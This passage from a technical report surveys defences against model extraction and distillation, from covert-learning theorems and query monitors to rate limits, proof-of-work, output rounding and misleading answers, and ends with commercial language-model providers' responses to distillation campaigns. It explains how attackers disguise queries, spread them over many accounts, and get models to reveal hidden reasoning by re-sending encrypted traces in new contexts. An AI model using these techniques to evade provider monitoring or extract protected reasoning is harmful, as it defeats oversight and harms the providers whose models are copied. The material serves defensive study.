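The weak point is that queries can look random to the detector without being random. Karchmer's main theorem concerns models that can be computed by a decision tree of polynomial size, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input features. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time observational defence with a basic form of completeness can be sound for these models.

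### Hiding a question in random-looking queries

The theorem builds on covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in *Covert Learning* (2021) with other uses in mind as well. One was to help a drug company that orders experiments from an outside laboratory and doesn't want the laboratory to profit from the results.

A covert learner must end up with a good model, while an observer who sees every query and answer learns no more than random examples would reveal. Canetti and Karchmer formalise this by requiring that an efficient program, the simulator, can produce a fake record of the exchange that no efficient observer can tell from a real one. The simulator gets random examples of the target function but cannot query it, and does not know what kind of model the learner is looking for.

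Their simplest example is a parity function, which takes a string of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of certain secret positions contain a 1. Suppose there are six positions and the secret ones are 1, 4 and 6. An undisguised attacker would send 100000, 010000 and so on, and each answer would reveal whether that position counts. A detector could easily spot strings with a single 1.

A covert learner starts with six random strings:

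| Label | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 011011 | 1 |
| B | 110100 | 0 |
| C | 101110 | 0 |
| D | 000111 | 0 |
| E | 110010 | 1 |
| F | 001100 | 1 |

To find out whether position 1 counts, the learner privately picks some of these strings, say A and C, and adds them position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. The sum is 110101. Flipping position 1 gives 010101. The learner also flips a few positions at random as noise, here only position 3, and sends 011101. The model answers 0.

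Parities add up in the same way as the strings, so A and C together contributed 1 + 0 = 1 to that answer. Removing this contribution turns the 0 into a 1, which means that position 1 is secret. The noise didn't affect the result because it hit position 3, which is not secret. If it had hit position 4, the result would have been wrong, so the learner repeats the procedure with fresh random strings and takes a majority vote.

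An observer who doesn't know that the learner picked A and C sees seven strings with no apparent pattern. With only six strings, the observer could try all 64 possible selections, but with a thousand there are far too many. The random flips prevent the observer from finding the selection by ordinary algebra. This is the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, which says that no efficient algorithm can distinguish

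(X, Xs ⊕ e) from (X, r).

Here the columns of X are the random strings, s marks which of them are selected, e is the noise, r is a purely random string, and ⊕ is addition with 1 + 1 = 0. The disguised query is Xs ⊕ e ⊕ u, where u is the string the learner wanted to send, which has a single 1. If Xs ⊕ e looks random, it still looks random after the learner adds u.

In Canetti and Karchmer's version, the model also answers wrongly at random, with probability 1/√n for n positions. Without these errors, the extractor would not need a disguise. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) note in *Covert Quantum Learning* that anyone can find an error-free parity from roughly n random examples by solving linear equations.

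For decision trees, the model's answers can be exact, because researchers believe that small trees are already hard to learn from random examples. The learner uses similar masks but cannot decode each answer separately, because a tree's answer on the sum of two inputs is not generally the sum of its answers on each, as it is for a parity. It therefore combines many answers to estimate which parities of a few positions agree with the model unusually often, and builds the copy from those. This needs the stronger assumption that LPN stays hard even for algorithms with far more than polynomial time.

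### Testing the argument

The argument against a guaranteed detector has four premises:

1. The detector is efficient and judges clients by their queries.
2. It admits clients who send independent random inputs, because honest clients may do so.
3. No efficient program can tell a covert learner's queries from such inputs.
4. The answers to those queries are enough to copy the model.

The detector's alarm rates for covert learners and for honest clients can therefore differ only by a negligible amount. If it flags 0.1% of honest clients, it also flags about 0.1% of covert learners, because a detector that did noticeably better could be used to break LPN efficiently. The covert learner doesn't need to know anything about the detector and can choose all the queries in advance, whereas an attacker trying to evade PRADA has to tailor the queries to PRADA's particular test.

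The limit on computing time is essential, since a provider with unlimited time could search through every possible mask. But knowing the model doesn't help the provider, because the disguise in the decision-tree result has to work even against an observer who chose the target model. The theorem doesn't cover evidence other than the queries, such as payment details.

The premise about honest clients is the hardest to transfer to real services. In the decision-tree result, honest inputs are uniformly random bits. Such inputs might roughly describe a table of unrelated yes-or-no features, but as images they are static, which a simple filter could reject. Karchmer extends the disguise to some distributions in which each feature is independent but has its own frequency, but only for models that depend on very few features, a number that grows logarithmically with the input's length. Neighbouring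 pixels and words are far from independent, so these results do not show how to disguise extraction as photographs or English sentences.

Theorists have also studied learners whose queries must stay close to genuine examples. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) proves that querying examples with a few bits changed is enough to learn some classes of function, including polynomials with few terms. The result holds for any input distribution in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. Canetti and Karchmer observe that such queries resemble the data but fall short of the pair's own requirement, which applies to the whole record. A detector such as SEAT could still find the repeated small alterations.

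The LPN assumption is unproven but reasonable to rely on. Cryptographers use it to build encryption, and Canetti and Karchmer show that their own masks can be used to agree on a secret key. If someone found a fast algorithm for LPN, this proof would fail, but a sound detector still might not exist.

Some neural networks compute the same function as a small decision tree. The theorem therefore implies that no detector can guarantee protection for every network of a given size, provided that honest inputs are of the kind the theorem assumes. It does not show that anyone can covertly copy a particular image classifier or language model.

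A covert learner could still query such a network, because Canetti and Karchmer's method does not require the target to be a tree. It searches for a copy that matches the network nearly as well as the best small decision tree would. Such a copy might be useful for a credit-scoring network with yes-or-no inputs, but would probably be poor for a large image classifier. The method also does not disguise cryptanalytic extraction, which needs numerical inputs placed very precisely around critical points.

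### What a limit on queries changes

A cap on queries can stop a covert learner, because the theorem guarantees only that the number of queries is polynomial, which can still be very large. In the parity example, the noise makes each decoded answer only slightly better than a coin toss. Canetti and Karchmer prove that it is right at least 50.1% of the time when n is large.

With 1,000 positions, the construction gives a figure of about 50.8%. Finding every secret position with 99% confidence then takes about 70,000 rounds of 2,000 queries, or 140 million queries. An undisguised attacker needs only 9,000 queries, nine for each position. At a tenth of a cent per query, the disguise raises the price from $9 to $140,000. The construction is only a demonstration and was not optimised to reduce cost, so a better one might cost much less.

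The cap works because it gives up some completeness, so honest clients with a lot of data can no longer use the model freely. It also has to limit the attacker's total queries across all accounts. It offers little protection for a model like the 50-feature sum, since a cap of 50 queries would make the service almost useless.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* uses a statistical argument instead of a hardness assumption. It considers an attacker with many accounts whose queries follow the same distribution as those of some honest group. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the attacker in at most α/π of weeks. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and an honest group in 20% of weeks, the test can catch the attacker in at most 5% of weeks, however much computing power the provider has. The problem is realistic,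 since in tests on chat records, simulated honest teams evaluating a model set off one detector in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did.

When the attacker's queries do differ from honest ones, the provider can detect the difference eventually, and a cap limits how much the attacker gets in the meantime. Suppose a share p of ordinary queries would be useful for copying the model. An attacker who sends n queries can include the pn useful ones that ordinary traffic would contain, plus about

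√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

more before the best test is likely to notice. With the measured p of 1.48%, α of 1%, and 19,680 queries over twelve weeks, the attacker gets about 291 useful queries plus 51. Sending four times as many queries only doubles the extra amount. This calculation assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch, and an attacker has more room if it doesn't.

### Which claims remain available

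Inspection is still useful against the attacks people actually run. The detectors in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* caught undisguised campaigns in 86–100% of test weeks, with about 2% false alarms. When a campaign escaped every detector, a small model trained on the answers it collected gained at most 42% as much as one trained on the answers from an undisguised campaign. But the attacker controlled 14–50% of the accounts in these tests, and no detector was both reliable and well calibrated when that share was 2.5% or less.

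*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* found that MMD and SEAT recognised an attack that generated its own templates and follow-up questions, but that queries from a fixed, natural-looking pool were largely indistinguishable from honest ones. The detectors were responding to how the attacker produced the queries, so detecting one attack is little evidence that they would detect an attacker who produces queries differently.

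The theory has not moved much closer to practice since 2021. Anand and colleagues, including Karchmer, acknowledge that there has been little progress on new algorithms for covert learning, and suggest that the strict definition and the need for hardness assumptions may explain this. Their own methods avoid those assumptions in quantum settings, but several do so by giving the learner a second, private source of information about the target. A client of a prediction service usually has no such source.

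A provider can therefore claim that its detector catches particular attacks at a measured rate on its own traffic, or that evading the detector takes more queries or yields a worse copy. It cannot claim that the detector would catch every extraction attack, or that a client who passes inspection has not copied the model. A proof may still be possible for a service whose clients cannot choose their inputs, such as one that accepts only authenticated readings from a sensor the client cannot control. The provider would also have to show that the model is hard to learn from those readings.

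## Limiting, charging for or altering the answers to suspect queries

Most alarms in a large service are false, so a provider that bans every flagged client will mostly ban honest ones. The milder options are to ration a suspect client's queries, charge more for each one, or return answers that are less useful for training a copy. The provider can apply some of these measures to every client, without a detector.

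They are also hard to classify as either query inspection or network modification. It helps to ask whether each method needs to read the query and whether it changes the network.

### Rate limits and query budgets

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send per minute or per day, and a query budget caps the total. The provider only has to count each account's queries, so both limits work even if it can't read them.

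How much a query limit hinders an attacker depends mostly on the attacker's data. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives typical numbers of queries for attacks on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column below assumes a limit of 1,000 queries a day.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Queries | Time needed |
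|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | Images like the training data | 8,000 | 8 days |
| Knockoff | Other natural photographs | up to 50,000 | 50 days |
| JBDA | A few genuine images and altered copies | up to 150,000 | 5 months |
| Data-free | Artificial images | 20 million | 55 years |

An attacker who already has many images of the right kind can use MixMatch, a training method that needs labels for only a few of them. The attacker then needs only a few thousand labels from the service, and a limit of about 1,000 queries a day would delay them by no more than about a week. The same limit would make data-free extraction impractical, and would stretch the three million queries of the 2020 cryptanalytic attack to about eight years.

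These times are for one account, and with 100 accounts the Knockoff attack takes half a day. The limit also prevents a shop that wants to sort 20,000 product photographs a day from using the service, unless the provider raises the limit for customers it trusts.

### Charging in computing time

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed making a client's computer solve a puzzle called HashCash, which bitcoin mining also uses, before the client can read an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the client looks for an ending that gives the whole string a hash (a fixed-length number computed from the string) starting with k zeros in binary. The client can only guess, and needs 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

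The server sets k according to how much the client seems to have learned. To estimate this, the owner divides the training data among many models, called teachers, and has them vote on every query. When nearly all the teachers agree, the answer reveals little about any particular training example, so the query is cheap. This measure comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a system's answers can reveal about individual records. The cost of a query rises with the probability that random noise in the vote count would change the winner, which is

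½ · Σ erfc( (n* − nᵢ) / 2σ ).

Here n* is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ is the number for class i, σ is the size of the noise, and the sum covers all the losing classes. erfc falls from 1 at zero towards 0 as its input grows. With 250 teachers and σ = 10, as in the tests on handwritten digits, the probability is practically zero for a vote of 240 to 10 and about 24% for a vote of 130 to 120.

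The server adds up each client's costs and compares the total with what it would expect from an honest client who sent the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the solving time grows as 1.0075ˣ, so it doubles for every 93 units of difference. The server has to store only one number per client.

| Target | Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
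|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Honest | 10,000 | 74 s | 84 s | – |
| Digits | Knockoff | 10,000 | 74 s | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | – |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff | 30,000 | 494 s | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data-free | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles slowed honest clients by 14% on digits and 23% on CIFAR-10, and made the Knockoff attacks 289 and 174 times slower. These slowdowns are large, but the attacks took very little time to begin with. Twenty-four hours on one computer is still little effort compared with building the model, and an attacker can rent a faster computer or several of them.

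The defence slowed MixMatch by only 24%, about as much as it slowed an honest client, and MixMatch produced the best copy of all. Dziedzic and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew exactly how much delay each query would incur and, from images like the training data, sent those with the shortest delays. That attacker couldn't get below an honest client's delay, because such images all incur about the same delay, but an honest client's delay is already small.

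As in most of the detector tests, the honest clients' images came from the same collection as the training data. The hospital with the unusual scanner would therefore probably have to do extra computation, as a Knockoff attacker does. Clients could also spread their queries over several accounts to keep each total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the computation required for each query independently of the client's history, but leave this for future work.

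### Rounding scores or returning only the label

The simplest ways to alter an answer are to round the scores or leave them out, which the provider can do for every client. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried rounding against attacks that recover a simple model by solving equations. Rounding probabilities to two or three decimals weakened these attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used only labels.

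Rounding should hinder cryptanalytic extraction more, because this kind of attack measures very small differences between answers. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT course project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested this by rounding the outputs of small ReLU networks to multiples of 2¹⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of bits. At N = 32, the average answer changed by one part in ten billion, which no client would notice. The 2020 attack succeeded in eight of nine trials at N = 64, but in none of the nine at N = 32.

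They then adapted the attack to measure slopes over distances long enough for the output to change by many rounding steps. On networks with one hidden layer, the new attack succeeded in all six trials at N = 32 and N = 20, in five at N = 18 and in one at N = 16. It failed in every trial at N = 14 and below. Coarser rounding requires longer distances, and eventually another neuron switches within the distance measured, which spoils the measurement.

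This definition of "success" is generous because it allows an average error of up to half the average output. The best copies had errors of about 0.01% at N = 32 and still below 10% at N = 20.

One of the project's own results suggests that the limit near N = 16 doesn't hold for all networks. In a single trial on a network with two hidden layers, the attack produced a copy with an error of about 11% at N = 8, a setting that Noman and colleagues elsewhere call safe. If the limit did hold for all networks, rounding would be a very good defence against this kind of attack, since it would change the answers by only five parts in a million. The largest network they tested had only about 3,300 parameters, so it is hard to say where the limit lies for a useful model. Coarser rounding did raise the number of queries the attack needed on that network, from 7.7 million at N = 32 to 12.2 million at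 N = 18, and they sensibly suggest combining rounding with rate limits.

Rounding the network's weights instead of its answers, which is a network modification, gave less protection. The original attack remained nearly perfect with 16-bit weights, because a network with rounded weights still has clean slopes and creases, only in slightly different places.

Returning only the label is the extreme case of rounding. Researchers regarded it as a defence against functionally equivalent extraction until a group demonstrated extraction from labels in 2024. With only labels, the attacker can't measure slopes and has to work out the weights from the shape of the boundaries between classes. This takes more queries. With two classes, each answer gives at most one bit of information, so locating a point on the boundary to 40 binary digits takes about 40 queries, whereas the 2020 attack could calculate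 a critical point from a handful of numerical answers.

Carlini and others published a polynomial-time attack that needs only labels in 2025, although *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that the cost stays polynomial as networks get deeper. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports a method that recovers all the neurons' signs exactly and in polynomial time, but its test images were only 8 by 8 pixels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) combines signature and sign recovery in one attack. Wu and colleagues conclude that limiting output precision does not generally prevent cryptanalytic extraction. However, extraction is currently much harder when the attacker receives only labels.

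They are much less effective against learning-based extraction. The MixMatch attacker in the table above used only labels. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *QUEEN*, ran a Knockoff attack with 50,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92.7% accurate. The copy reached 87.4% accuracy with the full probabilities, 86.8% with probabilities rounded to one decimal, and 83.8% with labels alone. Rounding or withholding the probabilities doesn't change the accuracy of the provider's labels, so it disadvantages only clients who use the probabilities.

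### Answers that mislead the copy

Other methods return false probabilities, and sometimes a false label. In adaptive misinformation, which Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) introduced in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, the provider gives wrong answers to inputs that don't resemble the training data. An input counts as unusual if the network's highest class probability is below a threshold τ. To make this a better test, the owner also trains the network on unrelated images and teaches it to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it sees them. The owner trains a second network, f̂, to give the correct class a low probability. The client receives

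y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x),

where α is close to 0 when the main network is confident and moves towards 1 as its confidence falls below τ.

Kariyappa and Qureshi report that giving wrong answers to suspect queries lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40% and the accuracy for honest clients by less than 0.5%. But they measured the accuracy for honest clients on images that resemble the training data. A client who sends genuine but unusual images gets wrong answers without warning, which in a hospital would be worse than a refusal.

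Prediction poisoning, an earlier method that they describe, alters the answer to every query instead of singling out unusual ones:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · η.

The provider chooses α and looks for a set of false probabilities η that will send the copy's training in the wrong direction. Suppose there are three classes. The copy currently gives an image the probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the provider's true answer is y = (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Standard training changes the copy's three raw scores in the direction

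y − p = (0.3, −0.15, −0.15),

which makes the copy more confident in the first class. The changes to the copy's weights follow from these three numbers, so whoever controls y has some control over the weights. In prediction poisoning, the provider picks η to make the angle between the true and the false weight changes as large as possible.

In a related technique, gradient redirection, the provider chooses a direction in which to push the copy's weights. It then looks for the answer that pushes them furthest in that direction while staying within a set distance of the true answer. Each class contributes to the weight change in proportion to its probability, so the provider can find the best answer by moving probability to the class that pushes most in the chosen direction.

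The harm to honest clients depends on how much the provider changes the probabilities. Moving 0.3 from the first class to the second in the example gives (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). The label is still right, but a client who would have acted on 80% confidence now sees 50%. Moving 0.35 would change the label.

Both techniques require the provider to guess the state of the attacker's copy, usually by training stand-ins for it. Prediction poisoning also takes several gradient calculations per query, which Kariyappa and Qureshi say makes it orders of magnitude slower than their method, adaptive misinformation. In a test on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the provider's model was about 91% accurate under both defences. The attacker's copy reached 63.6% accuracy against prediction poisoning and 14.3% against adaptive misinformation.

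### Measuring a sequence before altering the answers

QUEEN combines a monitor with false answers. The monitor uses the network's internal features, which it reduces to points on a plane. Each class forms a cluster, and Chen and colleagues found that images near the centre of a cluster are the most useful for training a classifier. If a query lands at point z, the centre is c, and the average distance of training images from the centre is d, the sensitivity of the query is

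s = ½ · erfc( (‖z − c‖ − d) / d ).

This gives 0.92 at the centre, 0.5 at distance d and 0.08 at distance 2d. The monitor draws a small circle of radius r around each query within distance d of the centre, ignores queries that overlap with earlier ones, and estimates how much of the class the client has covered:

coverage = (r² / d²) · Σ s².

The limit was 0.2 in the main tests. If r were a twentieth of d, a client would reach that limit after roughly a hundred separate queries near the centre of a class.

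Beyond the limit, the provider returns answers that reverse the copy's training. In the three-class example, the reversed answer is 2p − y = (0.2, 0.45, 0.35), which also changes the label. Training on it changes the scores in the direction (−0.3, 0.15, 0.15), exactly opposite to the true answer's effect. When the formula gives negative numbers, the provider returns the valid set of probabilities that changes the scores in the most similar direction. Queries outside the central region always get distorted probabilities but keep their label.

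An honest client's images also fall near the centres, so an honest client who sends many queries can cross the limit. Adaptive misinformation has the opposite problem, because it penalises honest clients whose queries are unusual.

Chen and colleagues compared QUEEN with other defences on the CIFAR-10 classifier. The "best copy" below is the most accurate copy produced by twelve combinations of attacks, including some designed to reconstruct the true answers from the altered ones.

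| Defence | Copy trained directly on the answers | Best copy | Accuracy of the provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 87.4% | 92.7% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 86.8% | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| Label only | 83.8% | 85.2% | 92.7% |
| Prediction poisoning | 84.6% | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 83.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |
| Differential-privacy noise | 66.2% | 86.4% | 92.7% |
| QUEEN | 10.0% | 84.2% | 90.0% |

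In the first column of figures, QUEEN reduces the copy's accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. But an attacker who discards the probabilities and keeps only the labels gets a copy with 81% accuracy, and one who first reconstructs the true answers gets 84%. Against an adaptive attacker, QUEEN therefore took 3.2 points off the accuracy of the best copy and 2.7 points off that of the provider's own model. Returning only labels took 2.2 points off the copy and nothing off the provider's model.

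For this test, Chen and colleagues chose settings that kept the provider's labels intact under prediction poisoning and the noise. Stronger settings might have hurt the copies more. Reconstruction may also require the attacker to train many additional models to learn how the defence behaves. Even so, none of these defences made the best copy much worse, and the table gives little reason to prefer the complicated ones.

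### Noise that grows with what a client has learned

An attacker can average out random noise by repeating a query. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, showed that this works against earlier defences, which added the same amount of noise to every answer. Their method adds more noise as the client learns more about the model.

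The monitor measures how closely a client's queries and answers correlate with the training data, and subtracts what earlier queries had already revealed. The amount of noise depends on a number ε, called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more noise. If the client has already learned an amount L, and the owner will tolerate at most T, the next answer gets

ε(L) = √( p · (T − L) ), with p = 9E² / 4T³,

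where E is the total budget. With T = 10 and E = 20/3, p is 0.1. The first answer then gets ε = 1, an answer at L = 7.5 gets 0.5, and at L = 10 nothing is left.

For a model that answers yes or no, the provider can apply the noise only to inputs near the boundary between the two answers. It then returns the model's real answer with probability

½ + √(e²ᵋ − 1) / (2 + 2eᵋ).

The noise leaves the answer to a borderline query unchanged with a probability of 84% at ε = 1, 75% at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 0. If a tenth of an honest client's queries are borderline, the noise reverses 1.6% of all the client's answers at first, when ε = 1, and 5% by the end, when ε = 0.

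These defences depend on the monitor noticing an extraction in time. In a test on a spam filter with 46 input features, the attacker repeated 47 queries 17 times each, and the copy agreed with the original on 70% of test messages. The new monitor estimated the extraction at 61%, while the decision-tree monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues estimated it at 29%. After 36 repetitions, the copy agreed on 90%, and the two monitors gave 82% and 60%. The new monitor is clearly better, but agreement overstates how well a yes-or-no model has been copied, because guessing already agrees about half the time. The other models in the tests were similarly small, with at most 112 input features.

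### Where these methods fall

| Method | Needs to read the query? | Changes the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or query budget | No | No |
| Calibrated proof of work | Yes | No |
| Rounding or label-only answers | No | No |
| Adaptive misinformation | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction poisoning or gradient redirection | Yes | No |
| QUEEN | Yes | No |
| Monitoring-based noise | Yes | No |

"Reading" a query here means using it for anything beyond the ordinary prediction. Prediction poisoning doesn't judge the client, but the provider still has to run the query through a model that stands in for the attacker's copy. Proof of work reads queries only to calibrate the puzzle's difficulty. A puzzle of fixed difficulty would need at most a counter, but it would slow honest clients and attackers equally.

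Adaptive misinformation is the only one of these defences that both modifies the network and inspects queries. The owner retrains the network to give low confidence on unusual inputs, and the provider then uses that confidence to decide which queries to answer falsely. QUEEN also uses additional networks, but leaves the original unchanged.

A defence by Lee and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues included in their tests, is harder to classify. It adds a final layer to the model that distorts the probabilities but keeps the top class. In practice this is output alteration, even though it adds to the network, because all the original weights remain and the owner can remove the layer at any time. A provider could build rounding into a final layer in the same way. The distinction matters if someone else hosts the model, because the host could remove the layer but would find it much harder to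 undo a change spread through the weights.

The methods that don't read queries could most easily work with private inference. The provider may not see the answers either, so it would have to round the scores or add noise to them inside the protected computation. A query limit needs no such change, as long as the provider can tell which account is sending each query.

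## Query inspection in commercial language-model services

Companies that sell access to large language models use most of these measures together to guard against distillation. They inspect queries, ban accounts or limit their usage, charge for some suspicious requests, and withhold part of the model's output.

Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes such authorised uses from "adversarial" distillation. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, explained that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regarded the activity they had detected as a breach of contract because its purpose was to train competing models. Detection therefore requires inferring why a customer wants the answers.

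The boundary is also disputed. *The distillation panic*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes training on the outputs of closed commercial models as a long-standing grey area. Its author works on Olmo, a family of openly published models distilled from a mixture of open and closed ones.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It said they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used commercial proxy services, which resell access.

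| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | Anthropic's evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
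| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing that matched public product plans |

The grading requests show that distillation can involve more than copying answers. A developer can have Claude grade another model's work and then train a model with reinforcement learning, using the grades to reward good attempts.

Anthropic looked partly at the content of the requests. One example it gives is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A single prompt like this is harmless, but Anthropic saw tens of thousands of similar prompts arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

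It also looked at the accounts. Those it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. IP addresses, which identify the connections requests come from, helped link accounts to each other, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The academic detectors described earlier used none of this information, much of which is available without reading the queries.

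The account evidence is important because ordinary data processing also typically involves many repetitive requests. A publisher that wants summaries of 50,000 articles will send the same instructions 50,000 times, but it has no obvious reason to spread the work over hundreds of accounts under false names.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the attributions, but it did not publish the records behind them, so outsiders can't check how many of the 16 million exchanges were used to train a rival model. Toner describes them as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be" distillation attempts, and Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic's interest in the matter also goes beyond protecting its product, since in the same post it uses the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

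Interconnects judged the likely impact of the three companies' operations "very mixed", because distillation can help a developer a great deal with a skill it has no training process for, but much less with others. Sokhansanj, writing for Lawfare, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models further.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

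### A few requests from each account

The February figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account. In two later campaigns, the average was far lower.

In a report published in September, Anthropic described a ten-day period in which Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day. OpenAI described a campaign in July that sent 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, an average of at most four requests per user.

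VarDetect needs 100 queries to assess an account, so it would never have assessed the average account in either campaign. The provider has to group the accounts first, and a shared payment method or connection can narrow the search to a few thousand accounts worth comparing.

The requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed pose a further difficulty because they came from people using Kimi, Moonshot's own service, who wanted answers to real questions. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that one inquiry, which Anthropic linked to China's People's Liberation Army, sought an analysis of surveillance footage. A request like that may break Anthropic's rules for other reasons, but most questions from Kimi's customers presumably look much like those from Claude's. A detector that compares the text of queries with honest traffic would therefore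 find little, since the relayed queries differ mainly in the route they took.

Proxy services create a milder version of the same problem by mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic said that one such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as it lost them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider that takes weeks to investigate a campaign will therefore lose much of what it wanted to protect.

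OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. OpenAI found related prompts across more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped them all by 28 July. The 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI did not say how many succeeded.

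### Why reasoning is worth hiding

The July campaign targeted the models' reasoning. Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. These traces are valuable training data because they include the abandoned approaches and corrections that a finished answer leaves out. A student model trained only on the solution to a programming problem gets no example of how to find it.

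OpenAI and Anthropic therefore do not give API customers the full reasoning trace in readable form. This is output alteration applied to every customer. But the model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so both companies send the customer an encrypted copy. The customer's program returns this copy with the next request, and the model can then read it.

The weakness is that a customer may be able to get the model to reproduce the decrypted reasoning in its output. This does not require breaking the encryption, and OpenAI said that nobody broke it in the July campaign. Attackers instead sent the encrypted reasoning back in a different context from the one that produced it, such as another conversation.

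In early July, independent researchers found related weaknesses in the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and showed that they could use a weaker model to extract the reasoning of a stronger model from the same company. After they reported this to the companies, they could no longer carry out the same attacks. This is one of the few pieces of outside evidence that any of the fixes work, although it covers only the attacks they had tried. Another group then found a gap in OpenAI's August fixes, and OpenAI closed the gap on 23 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

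### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced new defences that mostly protect reasoning traces. They restrict how customers can move traces, detect attempts to extract them, and make repeated attempts expensive.

The restrictions on movement work without judging whether a customer is suspicious. When a customer returns encrypted reasoning, the service checks that the instructions, tools and messages before it are unchanged since the model produced it. If they have changed, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have the reasoning removed and continue without it. Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* explains that changing the earlier conversation is a common way to make Claude print its reasoning. The check first covered accounts opened on or after 31 August, where Anthropic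 saw most of the abuse, and it covers every account on the later models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read traces from newer ones. On several of the newer models, an account can use only traces that it or a linked account produced. If Anthropic bans an account that has been collecting encrypted traces, the attacker therefore can't simply move them to a new one.

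Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to detect extraction attempts. It may work like the system Anthropic has described for safeguarding against other kinds of misuse. In that earlier system, a program that needs very little computation examines the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. The system added only about 1% to the total computation.

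When a service inspects queries in two stages, the first stage can be imprecise. Suppose it flags 5% of honest requests and the second stage clears 98% of those. The system then blocks only 0.1% of honest requests, and the second stage, which takes more computation, runs on only about one request in twenty. But an attack gets through if either stage misses it.

Anthropic combines this with bans, usage caps and charges. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September, it has also charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. Repeated attempts therefore cost more money, much as Dziedzic and colleagues' puzzles make them take more computing time. Anthropic also turned away paying traffic amounting to trillions of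 tokens, the word fragments it bills for.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

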